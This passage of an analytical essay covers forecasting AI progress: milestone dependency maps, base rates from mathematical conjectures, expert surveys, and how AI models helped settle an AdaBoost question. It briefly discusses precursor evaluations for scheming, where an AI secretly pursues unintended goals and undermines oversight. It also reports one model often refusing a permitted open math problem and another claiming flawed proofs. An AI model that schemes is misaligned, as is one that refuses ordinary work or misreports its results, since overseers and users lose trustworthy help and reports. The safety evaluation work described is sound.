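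They also prefer false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggest a low threshold for calling a milestone a canary. If missing a warning is 20 times as bad as having to monitor a milestone, monitoring is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 5% chance of preventing a missed warning. But if the threshold is too low, nearly every milestone becomes a canary, and the map is no longer useful for deciding what to watch.

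Cremer and Whittlestone suggest tracking publications about each canary, developing benchmarks for it and asking forecasters to predict progress on it. They warn, however, that naming key problems may speed up work on them. Someone following this advice for flexible memory would flag Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presents a new way for language models to retain knowledge in continual learning.

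### The order in which abilities arrived

Language models offer a partial test of the map because they have gained some of the abilities on it but not others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognition into ten areas, each worth up to 10 points, and assesses two OpenAI models with tasks adapted from human psychological tests. The table shows the five areas most relevant to the map.

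| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing, including correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 had full marks in language and mathematics while it still scored zero for storing new memories. Later results fit the same pattern. By 2026, AI models could supply the key arguments for Wang's answer to the AdaBoost question, but Asawa and colleagues still considered reliable continual learning an open problem.

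This order is consistent with the map, where grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on symbol-like representations but not on flexible memory, and so could arrive before it. But someone who had tracked only flexible memory would have had no warning of the progress in mathematics. This matters for a forecaster who can track only one of the two canaries, though Cremer and Whittlestone recommended tracking both.

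It is much harder to determine whether the models gained symbol-like representations first. Nobody designed GPT-5 around a separate store of explicit symbols, which counts against the strictest version of the arrow, in which a system needs such a store to learn grammar. A defender of the map can reply that training produces something symbol-like inside the network. To avoid a circular argument, researchers would need to identify these representations without relying on good grammar or the other abilities they are supposed to explain. Models may also need fewer symbols inside the network because the text they read and write already consists of symbols.

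The arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning looks weaker than it did in 2020. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which includes working out hidden rules, but 0 for storing memories. Later models also did very well on Chollet's ARC puzzles. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrow because they thought a system has to retrieve representations of earlier observations to reason by analogy. But the model's input contains all the observations in a puzzle, so the model doesn't need to have stored them.

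A long input can replace memory in other tasks too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once, as a stand-in for long-term memory. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents an optimistic argument that long context windows could make continual learning unnecessary. New employees often need six months to become productive. If a model's context window could hold everything it encountered in six months, the model might learn the job without any change to its weights.

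If the optimists are right, AI could reach HLMI without passing a milestone that many people consider a bottleneck. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* presents the opposing case. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex learns gradually. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus, and they are prone to catastrophic forgetting. This comparison supports the arrow from flexible memory to continual learning, but not the claim that HLMI requires either.

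If an ability arrives without its supposed prerequisite, a forecaster should become less confident in the dependency but not rule it out. Suppose the forecaster gives even odds that B depends on A. If it does, B has a hazard rate of 0.05 a year until A arrives; otherwise, the rate is 0.25 throughout. If A doesn't arrive within five years, the chance that B does is 22% if the dependency is real and 71% if it isn't. If B does arrive in that time without A, the forecaster's confidence in the dependency should fall from 50% to 24%.

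### Precursors of dangerous abilities

AI safety researchers have since proposed similar methods. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers break dangerous abilities down into what they call precursory capabilities and report these to government AI safety institutes before releasing a model. The analysis of accident sequences in nuclear power plants inspired the idea. They illustrate it with a burglar who needs locksmithing skills to rob a vault, and good hand-eye coordination to have those skills.

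Their main example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argue, for instance, that a system can't reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can first reason that others can affect it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes making such precursor abilities a standard measure in AI companies' safety policies.

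These links are stricter than most of Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows because the precursor has to be indispensable. A single system with the dangerous ability but not the precursor would refute such a link, but it would only weaken the case for an arrow that means one development makes another more likely. Strict links are therefore easier to test but harder to justify in advance.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that precursors will provide reliable warnings. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so soon that both appear between one evaluation and the next. Both may also appear at once because they have a common cause, or a breakthrough may bypass the expected sequence. The same objections apply to canaries. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes some time lag between milestones,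 and suggest that future maps include estimates of how long the lag will be.

Other researchers have collected warning signs without mapping how the signs depend on one another. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what milestones they expected or what evidence would considerably change their views. In the 22 transcripts where the subject came up, the most common answer was coding ability (eight mentions), followed by demonstrations of autonomous research (five). On a dependency map, AI that could do research on its own might well have more outgoing arrows than flexible memory, because it could help with almost every other milestone.

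Experiments could test some of these dependencies directly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when an ability will appear during training by monitoring a known precursor. It studies induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. To measure false alarms, the researchers also create training runs in which the ability never appears, either by removing the training signal it needs or by blocking part of the network's architecture.

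Researchers could use the same technique to test an arrow on a dependency map, by blocking the supposed prerequisite and checking whether the later ability still appears. They would first have to know what to block, which is difficult for something as broadly defined as flexible memory. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* acknowledges that most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and that leading AI companies have only single training runs of their largest models, with no blocked versions for comparison.

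## Estimating when a listed problem will be solved

A dependency map can show which problems matter most for later progress, but not when they will be solved. To estimate dates, a forecaster can look up how long similar problems stayed open, ask experts, or estimate how soon each missing piece will arrive and combine those estimates. All three methods need a question with a definite answer, which most lists don't provide.

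### Turning a complaint into a question

One limitation that experts named to Cremer was a lack of common sense. Nobody can usefully predict when that complaint will stop being true, because people who disagree about what common sense is could look at the same system in 2030 and reach opposite verdicts. A version that could be settled might read:

> Before the end of 2030, will an AI system score at least as high as the median of 100 randomly chosen adults on 500 previously unpublished questions about everyday objects and situations? Neither the system nor the adults may look anything up, and three judges who don't know which answers came from the system will mark the answers by majority vote.

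The comparison with adults sets the threshold, the new questions rule out memorised answers, and the blind marking stops judges from favouring either side. But the wording doesn't cover the possibility that nobody runs the test. If the answer then counts as no, forecasters have to allow for the chance that no one pays for the test. If the question becomes void, their forecasts are never scored. Even a yes wouldn't satisfy every critic, since a system could match the adults' score while making mistakes that no adult would make.

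AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* contains 32 tasks worded for this purpose, and Grace and colleagues used all of them in their 2016 survey. AI Impacts wrote the tasks before Cremer's interviews, but several correspond to limitations that the experts named in those interviews.

| Limitation | Task, shortened | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | Little (about 50,000 games for one champion, against perhaps 100 million for the program AlphaGo) |
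| Lacks common sense | Answer questions such as why the lights dim when the microwave goes on, better than an expert with internet access | Who judges the answers |
| Lacks explanatory models | Spend time in a virtual world, then write down the equations that govern it | How complicated the world is |
| Can't be interpreted | Explain a game-playing machine's moves so that the explanation feels complete to a layperson | Whether the explanation has to be true |

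According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a task counted as feasible in the survey if a lab with top-level resources would need under a year to get a system to do it, assuming the lab wanted to. This keeps commercial interest out of the forecast, which is sensible for a task like playing new levels of Angry Birds. But although a success would show that a task is feasible, years without one may only mean that no lab tried.

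*AI safety forecasting questions*, a longer list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, identifies questions that may be unresolvable more explicitly. Sempere rates each question from one to three stars for importance and labels the three-star questions by the approach they call for: a forecasting tournament, a research project, data gathering, or a quick estimate from rough assumptions. The label UF marks questions that look like forecasting questions but may be impossible, or too difficult, to resolve. Sempere calls the boundary between UF and tournament questions fairly arbitrary, because some forecasting platforms accept looser wording than others.

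One UF question is how long it will take to get from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%. Sempere defines automation as the share of the hours people worked in 2023 that would no longer be needed to produce the same kinds of output. By this measure, perhaps 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 is now automated, since people write their own emails instead of dictating letters. The definition is clear enough, but applying it could take a small research project. Another UF question concerns the Chinese government's total spending on training AI models, which it will probably not disclose.

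For cases like these, Sempere proposes a resolution council, a group of people who would give their best judgement on the resolution date. A council can settle a question about spending by weighing incomplete evidence. It helps much less with a UF question about how much risk of human extinction a particular training run creates because, as Sempere points out, the council might know no more than the forecasters did.

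Even a simple question about when an AI will solve a problem can leave unclear whether a solution found jointly with a human counts. Sempere's list includes the year in which an AI will solve one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, working with Anthropic's Claude models. The answer to Sempere's question is 2026 whether or not the joint proof counts, but the answer to a question about when an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis would depend on it. Epoch AI had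 to revise its policy on human-AI solutions in September 2026, while its benchmark was already running.

Forecasters need a careful criterion for "solved" even when a computer checks the proofs. *Left to Solve*, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, accepts only proofs that pass a check in the language Lean. It reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. But someone first has to translate each problem into Lean, and agents have produced valid proofs of wrongly translated problems, according to *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* in Tom's Guide. The site puts those proofs in a separate category. A forecaster's criterion should too, so that a translation error doesn't count as a solution.

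### Base rates from mathematics

Once the question is fixed, a forecaster can check how long similar problems stayed open. Mathematics has the longest records. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal and colleagues at AI Impacts took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, noted when each was posed and solved, and updated the list in 2020.

The difficulty is what to do with conjectures that are still open. Leaving them out would make solutions look too quick, because the slowest problems are the ones most likely to be missing. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical research, keeps each open conjecture in the calculation up to its present age and then drops it. The estimated share still open at age *t* is

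*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ* ÷ *nᵢ*) over all ages *tᵢ* up to *t* at which somebody solved a conjecture,

where *dᵢ* is the number solved at age *tᵢ* and *nᵢ* is the number still open and under observation just before.

Suppose mathematicians have solved three of five conjectures, after 20, 50 and 120 years, and the other two are still open at ages 30 and 80. At age 20, one of the five is solved, so *S* falls to 0.80. By age 50, the conjecture that is only 30 years old has dropped out of the calculation. One of the remaining three is solved at that age, so *S* falls to 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53. At age 120, the only conjecture left is solved and *S* falls to 0. The estimated median time to a solution is therefore 120 years, compared with 50 years if only the three solved conjectures are counted.

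The final drop to zero is an artefact that occurs whenever the longest-observed conjecture in a sample has been solved. Bergal's curve also ends at zero, after 750 years, and the fit leaves that point out. The rest of the data closely follow an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. For a half-life of *h* years, the chance of a solution within *t* years is

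*P* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

With *h* = 100 and *t* = 10, this is 1 − 2^(−0.1), or 6.7%. With the unrounded half-life it is 5.8%. An exponential curve implies a constant hazard rate, here about 0.7% a year, so a conjecture that has been open for two centuries has the same chance of being solved next year as one posed last week.

Bergal warns that the sample consists of conjectures people remember, which may bias the estimated half-life. The estimate is too short if people tend to forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and too long for ordinary problems if conjectures become famous because they are hard.

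The half-life also depends on what counts as solved. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides the problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 into 28 parts. Twelve had dated solutions, seven were open, and nine were disputed, partly solved or too vague to judge. The half-life is 156 years if those nine are treated as open and 63 years if they are treated as solved.

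A list may also mark a problem as solved years after it was solved. On a website that tracks the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Counting status changes would have made progress seem to speed up when people were partly finding older solutions in the literature.

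### The break in 2026

In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

If 68% of the problems are still open after half a year, a constant hazard rate implies

0.68 = 2^(−0.5/*h*), so *h* = 0.5 ÷ log₂(1/0.68), or about 0.9 years.

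At Bergal's rate, a forecaster would have expected about a third of a solution among 100 problems in six months. The table lists this half-life alongside others calculated in the same way from the counts in METR's note.

| Problems | Solved | Period | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered conjectures (Bergal) | – | Several centuries | About 100 years |
| Hilbert's problems, 28 parts (METR) | 12 | 1900 to August 2026 | 156 years |
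| Ben Green's problems, 101 parts (METR) | 13 | 2019–2025 | 35 years |
| 100 most-discussed problems (djbinder) | 32 | Six months of 2026 | 0.9 years |

As late as August, METR had seen only a modest acceleration in mathematics. It found three problems on well-known lists that people had solved with AI in 2026, and called this weak evidence. Small lists make a change hard to detect. The list kept by Green, a mathematician at Oxford, had averaged just under two solutions a year. METR counted three more in roughly the first eight months of 2026, one of them for only half a problem. At the old rate, there would be about a 13% chance of three or more solutions in eight months.

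Much of the evidence also came after METR's note. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once on October 6, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who observed that a week earlier forecasters had still expected that proof in 2035.

The half-life of 0.9 years is not a reliable replacement for 100 years, because the six-month window ends with a burst of results that prompted people to count them. If no more problems were solved in the next six months, the full-year count would still be 32, but the half-life would double to 1.8 years.

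The 68 unsolved problems may also be harder than the 32 that were solved. Suppose only 40 of the original 100 were within reach of current AI, and 32 of those, or 80%, were solved in six months. At the same rate, about six of the remaining eight would be solved in the next six months. A constant hazard rate shared by all the problems predicts about 22. Both models fit the 2026 count perfectly, but the difference between them should be obvious by mid-2027, unless better AI systems bring more problems within reach.

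The success rate depends on the list, too. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math*, by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), reports that 63% of the 372 were solved in full, which is 6% of those posed. OpenAI's release also contained proofs for 90 (18%) of the problems in ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models produced that ranking by comparing problems in pairs for importance, and ProofAtlas states that it is not a forecast of which ones will be solved next.

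A forecaster would learn more from the problems OpenAI's model failed to solve, but Hindustan Times reports that the company has not released data on which of the 4,000 these were. Without that data, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate separate success rates for, say, old and new problems, or judge how closely a given problem resembles the ones the model solved.

Mowshowitz's post gives a good answer to the suspicion that AI is only solving famous problems that happen to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can have chosen it afterwards to fit the results. But it is only one problem, so it can't be used to estimate the solution rate for the rest.

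### Whether deep learning will follow mathematics

Bergal suggests using the conjectures as a guide only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. The questions that COLT publishes clearly do because they are mathematics, and AI systems have begun to answer them. Cremer's limitations differ because proposed solutions are harder to check. A program can check a proof with little computation, but to find out whether a new training method solves catastrophic forgetting, researchers have to train models, possibly large ones, and then agree on what the results mean.

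METR's data on algorithms are closer to this kind of work. One of its series follows a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. AI systems had made five of the recorded improvements, and those five together contributed a fairly small share of the progress. In another contest to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record training time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, not an unusually large improvement by past standards. None of METR's seven series on algorithms showed a clear acceleration.

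METR found this lag puzzling, and the possible explanations lead to different forecasts. If people have simply spent less on using AI for these tasks, more spending could quickly help deep learning catch up with mathematics. If the tasks are intrinsically harder for language models, the lag could last. AI companies may also be making such discoveries and keeping them secret, in which case public records are a poor guide to progress. METR's note predates the autumn's results in mathematics, and the record for algorithms may also have changed since then.

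Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI itself. This is plausible for a listed problem with a good benchmark, such as learning an unfamiliar database, but less clear for abstraction or common sense, where researchers dispute what a test would measure.

A forecaster who is unsure which of the two rates applies can take a weighted average of their predictions. If a deep learning problem is equally likely to follow the old half-life of 100 years or the new one of 0.9 years, the chance of a solution within ten years is about 53%, nearly all of which comes from the fast rate. The forecast can be updated much sooner than that, because the fast rate gives a 54% chance of a solution in the first year and the slow rate gives less than 1%. If the problem is still open after a year, confidence in the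 fast rate should fall from 50% to 32%.

### Asking experts for dates

Experts know things about a problem that a base rate leaves out, such as whether a promising method has just appeared. But their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The 2016 survey asked respondents to estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, and to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

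An important choice in writing a date question is whether to fix the probability or the year. Some respondents were asked for the years in which they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Others were given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked how likely HLMI was to exist by the end of each. Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve in both formats.

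*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up survey from 2019 that used two versions of the question. One asked for the year by which an event would reach a fixed probability, and the other asked for the probability that it would happen by a fixed year. Fixed probabilities led to timelines 57% shorter, which would turn a wait of 40 years into one of 17. Perhaps naming a 50% chance suggests that the event will happen eventually, while naming a year invites people to consider that it won't. Whatever the cause, a survey that uses only one version builds in an error far larger than most of the changes between surveys.

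Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from two machine learning conferences, received 524 responses and used 296 of them for the forecasts. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then combined the curves by taking the median of each of the two parameters. The combined curve gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. Every curve of this type eventually reaches 100%, so the method misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

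The same method puts the 2016 forecast at 2058, close to the 2019 forecast, but the two surveys used different definitions. The 2016 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply, while the 2019 definition required them only to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The easier target should have produced an earlier date if opinions had stayed the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cites this rewording as an obstacle to comparing the surveys.

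Zhang and colleagues partly avoided the problem by also asking the original question to people who had answered it in 2016. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but the comparison does at least use the same people and the same question.

The forecasts for single tasks moved the other way. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, while a different sample in 2019 expected it by 2034. A respondent could move the date for one task 25 years earlier and keep the same date for HLMI without contradiction, if they thought other tasks would be solved last. Faster progress on items near the top of a list therefore doesn't necessarily bring the final goal closer.

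Later editions went back to the original wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 people and reported the medians mentioned earlier, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. This gap is hard to explain given the wording. The original survey defined full automation as the point when machines *could* be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which again excludes adoption. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close.

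Respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway. Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, people in the 2016 survey had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone asked only about "every task". A list of open problems is a collection of hard cases, so it will probably have the same effect on a forecaster who uses it.

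The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel every month, so its results go out of date less quickly. By spring 2026, its experts and successful forecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier. In the institute's earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems, so later scores could be lower, but the experts still seem to have predicted this result years too late.

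Experts can also disagree so much that their median forecast is of little use. In a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which it did in 2026, while another quarter gave it only a 30% chance.

Comparing forecasters' records on short-term questions hasn't settled such disagreements. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at predicting AI progress in 2025. Their disagreement must therefore be about something that a year of benchmark scores doesn't reveal, such as which problems remain once the benchmarks are solved.

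### Adding up what is missing

A forecaster can list the problems that stand in the way of HLMI and estimate when each will be solved, rather than estimate a single date for HLMI. Combining these estimates can easily produce a large error, because the estimates alone can't determine whether the problems are independent. Suppose HLMI requires solutions to five problems, and each has a 50% chance of being solved within ten years. The chance that all five are solved in that time is about 3% (0.5⁵) if the problems are independent, but 50% if either all of them will be solved or none will.

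Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a single advance solves all five. If each problem's overall chance stays at 50%, its chance *q* without that advance has to satisfy

0.3 + 0.7 × *q* = 0.5, so *q* = 0.29.

If the problems are independent when the common advance doesn't come, the chance of solving all five is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29⁵, or about 30%. Solving all five separately contributes only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the forecaster's time is better spent estimating the probability of the advance than refining the five separate probabilities.

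One way to do so is to ask experts how likely causal reasoning is to be solved within ten years if continual learning is. The answer would still be 50% if the two problems were independent, and 100% if they were always solved together. In the example with a common advance, it is 71%. An expert who gives an answer close to 71% should not also accept a 3% chance that all five problems will be solved.

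Independence also delays the date by a surprising amount. If five independent problems each have a half-life of ten years, the median wait until the last one is solved is

10 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − 0.5^(1/5))), or about 29 years.

Someone who expects each obstacle to last about a decade could reasonably expect HLMI in one decade or in three, depending on how closely the obstacles are related.

The events of 2026 are some evidence that the solution dates of different problems are closely related. OpenAI's 372 results came from one model and covered most broad areas of mathematics. Better AI was a common cause of solutions to problems that a forecaster might well have treated as independent before the model existed, such as one in geometry and one in probability, because different people worked on them with different techniques. If AI systems become good at deep learning research, they could also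 be a common cause of solutions to otherwise unrelated items on Cremer's list. METR's data on algorithms are a reason not to take this for granted.

Duplicate entries make a forecast too pessimistic if the forecaster multiplies the entries' probabilities as if they were independent. For example, splitting continual learning into two entries with a 50% chance each halves the estimated chance that every problem on the list will be solved. Ten entries at 50% each would give about 0.1%, however much they overlapped.

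Items that HLMI may not require, such as grammar and interpretability, have the same effect. If *nᵢ* is the chance that item *i* is necessary and *pᵢ* the chance that it is solved in time, the chance that it doesn't block HLMI is 1 − *nᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*). With *n* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.5 this is 0.7, so five independent items give 0.7⁵, or 17%, instead of the 3% they would give if all were necessary. The correction matters much less if a common advance is likely. In the earlier example, dropping two of the five problems raises the answer only from 30% to 32%.

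Unlisted problems, by contrast, lower the forecast. Suppose there is a 40% chance that HLMI also requires solving an unlisted problem, and that this problem has a 50% chance of being solved in time, independently of the others. The 30% forecast is then multiplied by 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which gives 24%. The 40% is a guess and can't be estimated from the list itself. It might be possible to estimate it from experience with earlier lists if people kept track of how often an obstacle turned up that none of them had mentioned.

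Scoring the remaining gaps can replace some of the guesswork, but forecasters may be tempted to add up the points. For example, in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, GPT-4 scored 12 out of 50 in 2023 across the five areas compared earlier, and GPT-5 scored 31 in 2025. GPT-5 gained 19 points over GPT-4 and was 19 short of full marks, so a straight line through the totals would reach 50 around 2027.

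Extending a straight line through each area's scores gives a different forecast. Working memory rose from 2 to 4 points, so it would reach 10 after about three more intervals of the same length, in the early 2030s. Storing new memories stayed at 0, so its line never reaches 10. A model could have a total score of 90% with no ability to store new memories. If HLMI requires that ability, the total is the wrong score to extrapolate. But if a long context window can substitute for it, the missing points may not matter, and the more optimistic date could be more accurate.

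## Predicting which problems will be solved first

Forecasters who can't predict when researchers will solve each problem may still be able to predict the order. They could look at where researchers put their attention, which approaches experts favour, or how easily anyone can check a proposed answer. Ease of checking has the best record as a predictor so far, though most of that record comes from mathematics.

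### Research attention

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 1,573 papers in 2023 and 5,355 in 2026. *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the number of papers on several topics. The table adds each topic's share of all accepted papers.

| Topic | Papers in 2023 | Papers in 2026 | Share in 2023 | Share in 2026 |
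|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | Up to 100 | 851 | Up to 6.4% | 15.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95 | 424 | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Benchmarks | 8 | 154 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning | 9 | 145 | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The shares are more informative than the counts because the conference more than tripled in size. The number of papers on reinforcement learning (training by reward) increased four and a half times, but their share rose by only about two percentage points.

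Research attention often follows progress instead of predicting it. Almost 100 of the additional reasoning papers appeared in 2026, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were already in use. Papers on benchmarks multiplied because the old tests had become too easy for AI systems. Attention also shifts quickly. Papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, rose from 41 in 2023 to 255 in 2025. Image generation looked like the main direction of the decade, but a year later attention had shifted to reasoning.

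A decline is just as hard to interpret. Interest in learning from few examples appears to have fallen, but Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads a research group at the AIRI institute, told Kommersant that a topic often disappears because it has matured. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, seemed revolutionary a few years ago and is now a standard part of training. A forecaster who sees only the falling count can't tell whether researchers solved the problem, made it part of a larger one or gave up.

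The topics AI researchers will turn to next are fairly predictable. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which concepts researchers would study together for the first time. They used a keyword program, with manual corrections, to extract 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020. They linked concepts that appeared in the same title or abstract, which gave about 17.9 million links. The task was to rank ten million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked by 2021, predicting from one, three or five years earlier.

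They scored each ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random pair that became linked ranks above a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods combined machine learning with hand-picked features of the network, such as how many links each concept had and how many neighbours the two shared. These methods reached an AUC of up to 0.93 for pairs that at least one paper linked, and more than 0.99 for pairs that at least three papers linked. A much simpler method that just added up the two concepts' existing links still outperformed some of the machine learning models, which suggests that much of the predictability of attention comes from popular concepts staying popular.

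A forecaster with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, because only 1–3% of the pairs became linked. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 pairs will become linked, and the forecaster chooses a cutoff that flags 80% of these and 10% of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.93 allows. That gives 160 correct pairs and 980 wrong ones, so only 14% of the predictions would come true.

Even a correct prediction shows only that two concepts will appear together in papers. "Continual learning" and "large language model" can appear together in a thousand abstracts without anyone solving continual learning. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that a predicted link does not show how important the connection will be, and that the work with the most impact often combines distant fields in unexpected ways. A follow-up, *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge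 graphs* (2024), predicts which new pairs of concepts will have a high impact, with an AUC of 0.948. But high impact does not imply a solution, since researchers can build on a paper that solves nothing.

More attention should help solve any given problem, but it is a poor predictor of which problem will be solved first when they differ in difficulty. Suppose 200 papers a year address problem A, each with a 0.1% chance of solving it, and 20 papers a year address problem B, each with a 2% chance. The hazard rates are then about 0.2 a year for A and 0.4 for B, so B has a two in three chance of being solved first, although it gets a tenth of the attention.

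### Expert bets on approaches

Experts can also say which research approaches they expect to succeed. In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents could choose several from a list, and more of them chose cognitive science than artificial neural networks.

Most of the progress since then has come from neural networks trained on large datasets with fast hardware, so the experts' favourite, cognitive science, was a poor guide to the next decade. But it is hard to call the experts wrong, because respondents could choose both cognitive science and neural networks without ranking one above the other. The question was also about HLMI, which doesn't exist yet, so cognitive science could still turn out to matter.

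A better question would have mutually exclusive options and a checkable result. For continual learning, forecasters could ask which approach will first produce a 50% gain on Asawa and colleagues' benchmark: updated weights, an external memory or a very long input. Experts would divide 100% probability among these options and "other". The benchmark's best system in June 2026 used a long input but reached only about half that gain, so the leading approach could still change.

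### Why cheap checking helps

If AI systems can produce many attempts at an answer, the cost of a solution depends heavily on the cost of rejecting the failures. When each attempt costs *g* to generate and *c* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a solution is

(*g* + *c*) ÷ *p*.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs $1 to generate. If a program can check an attempt for 10 cents, a solution costs about $1,100. If an expert has to spend a day checking each attempt, at $500 a day, a solution costs about $501,000. The check also has to be reliable, because a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers would still pass about ten of them for every right one.

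Mathematical proofs can be checked reliably and with little effort, at least when they are written in a language such as Lean. According to *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a project of the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering, one large effort to produce such proofs resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. This 2.5% success rate would be far too low if a mathematician had to read every failed proof.

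### How AI helped settle the AdaBoost question

The question of whether AdaBoost's weights always settle into a repeating cycle is a good test case because it comes from machine learning but has a mathematical answer. Wang picked it from SolveAll partly because someone had already posed it in concrete terms.

Wang first gave the problem to three AI models in a single prompt. GPT-5.4 Pro made the most sophisticated attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 often refused because the problem was open, and Gemini Deep Think often claimed solutions with flaws that all three models could detect immediately. Telling the models to keep trying didn't help either.

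Wang divided the work between two models. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, while Claude Opus 4.6 read the attempts in a fresh conversation, summarised what they had established and suggested new directions. Wang decided which suggestions to follow. GPT-5.4 Pro tended to stick with the direction it had started on, whereas Claude, starting fresh each time, recommended changes much more readily. Claude's first four summaries led to no progress. The fifth described a choice between building a counterexample from two systems and proving a property that would rule out such counterexamples, and Claude assessed the property as probably false. When Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue the counterexample, it produced the construction.

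The counterexample combines two small learning problems, A and B. Once it has settled down, AdaBoost works on one of them at a time, in bursts of five steps. Each burst on A reduces A's distance from a certain repeating pattern to about 0.307 of what it was, and each burst on B reduces B's distance to about 0.452. AdaBoost always works on the problem that is further away, so the two distances stay roughly in balance. After *N*ᴀ bursts on A and *N*ʙ on B, this requires

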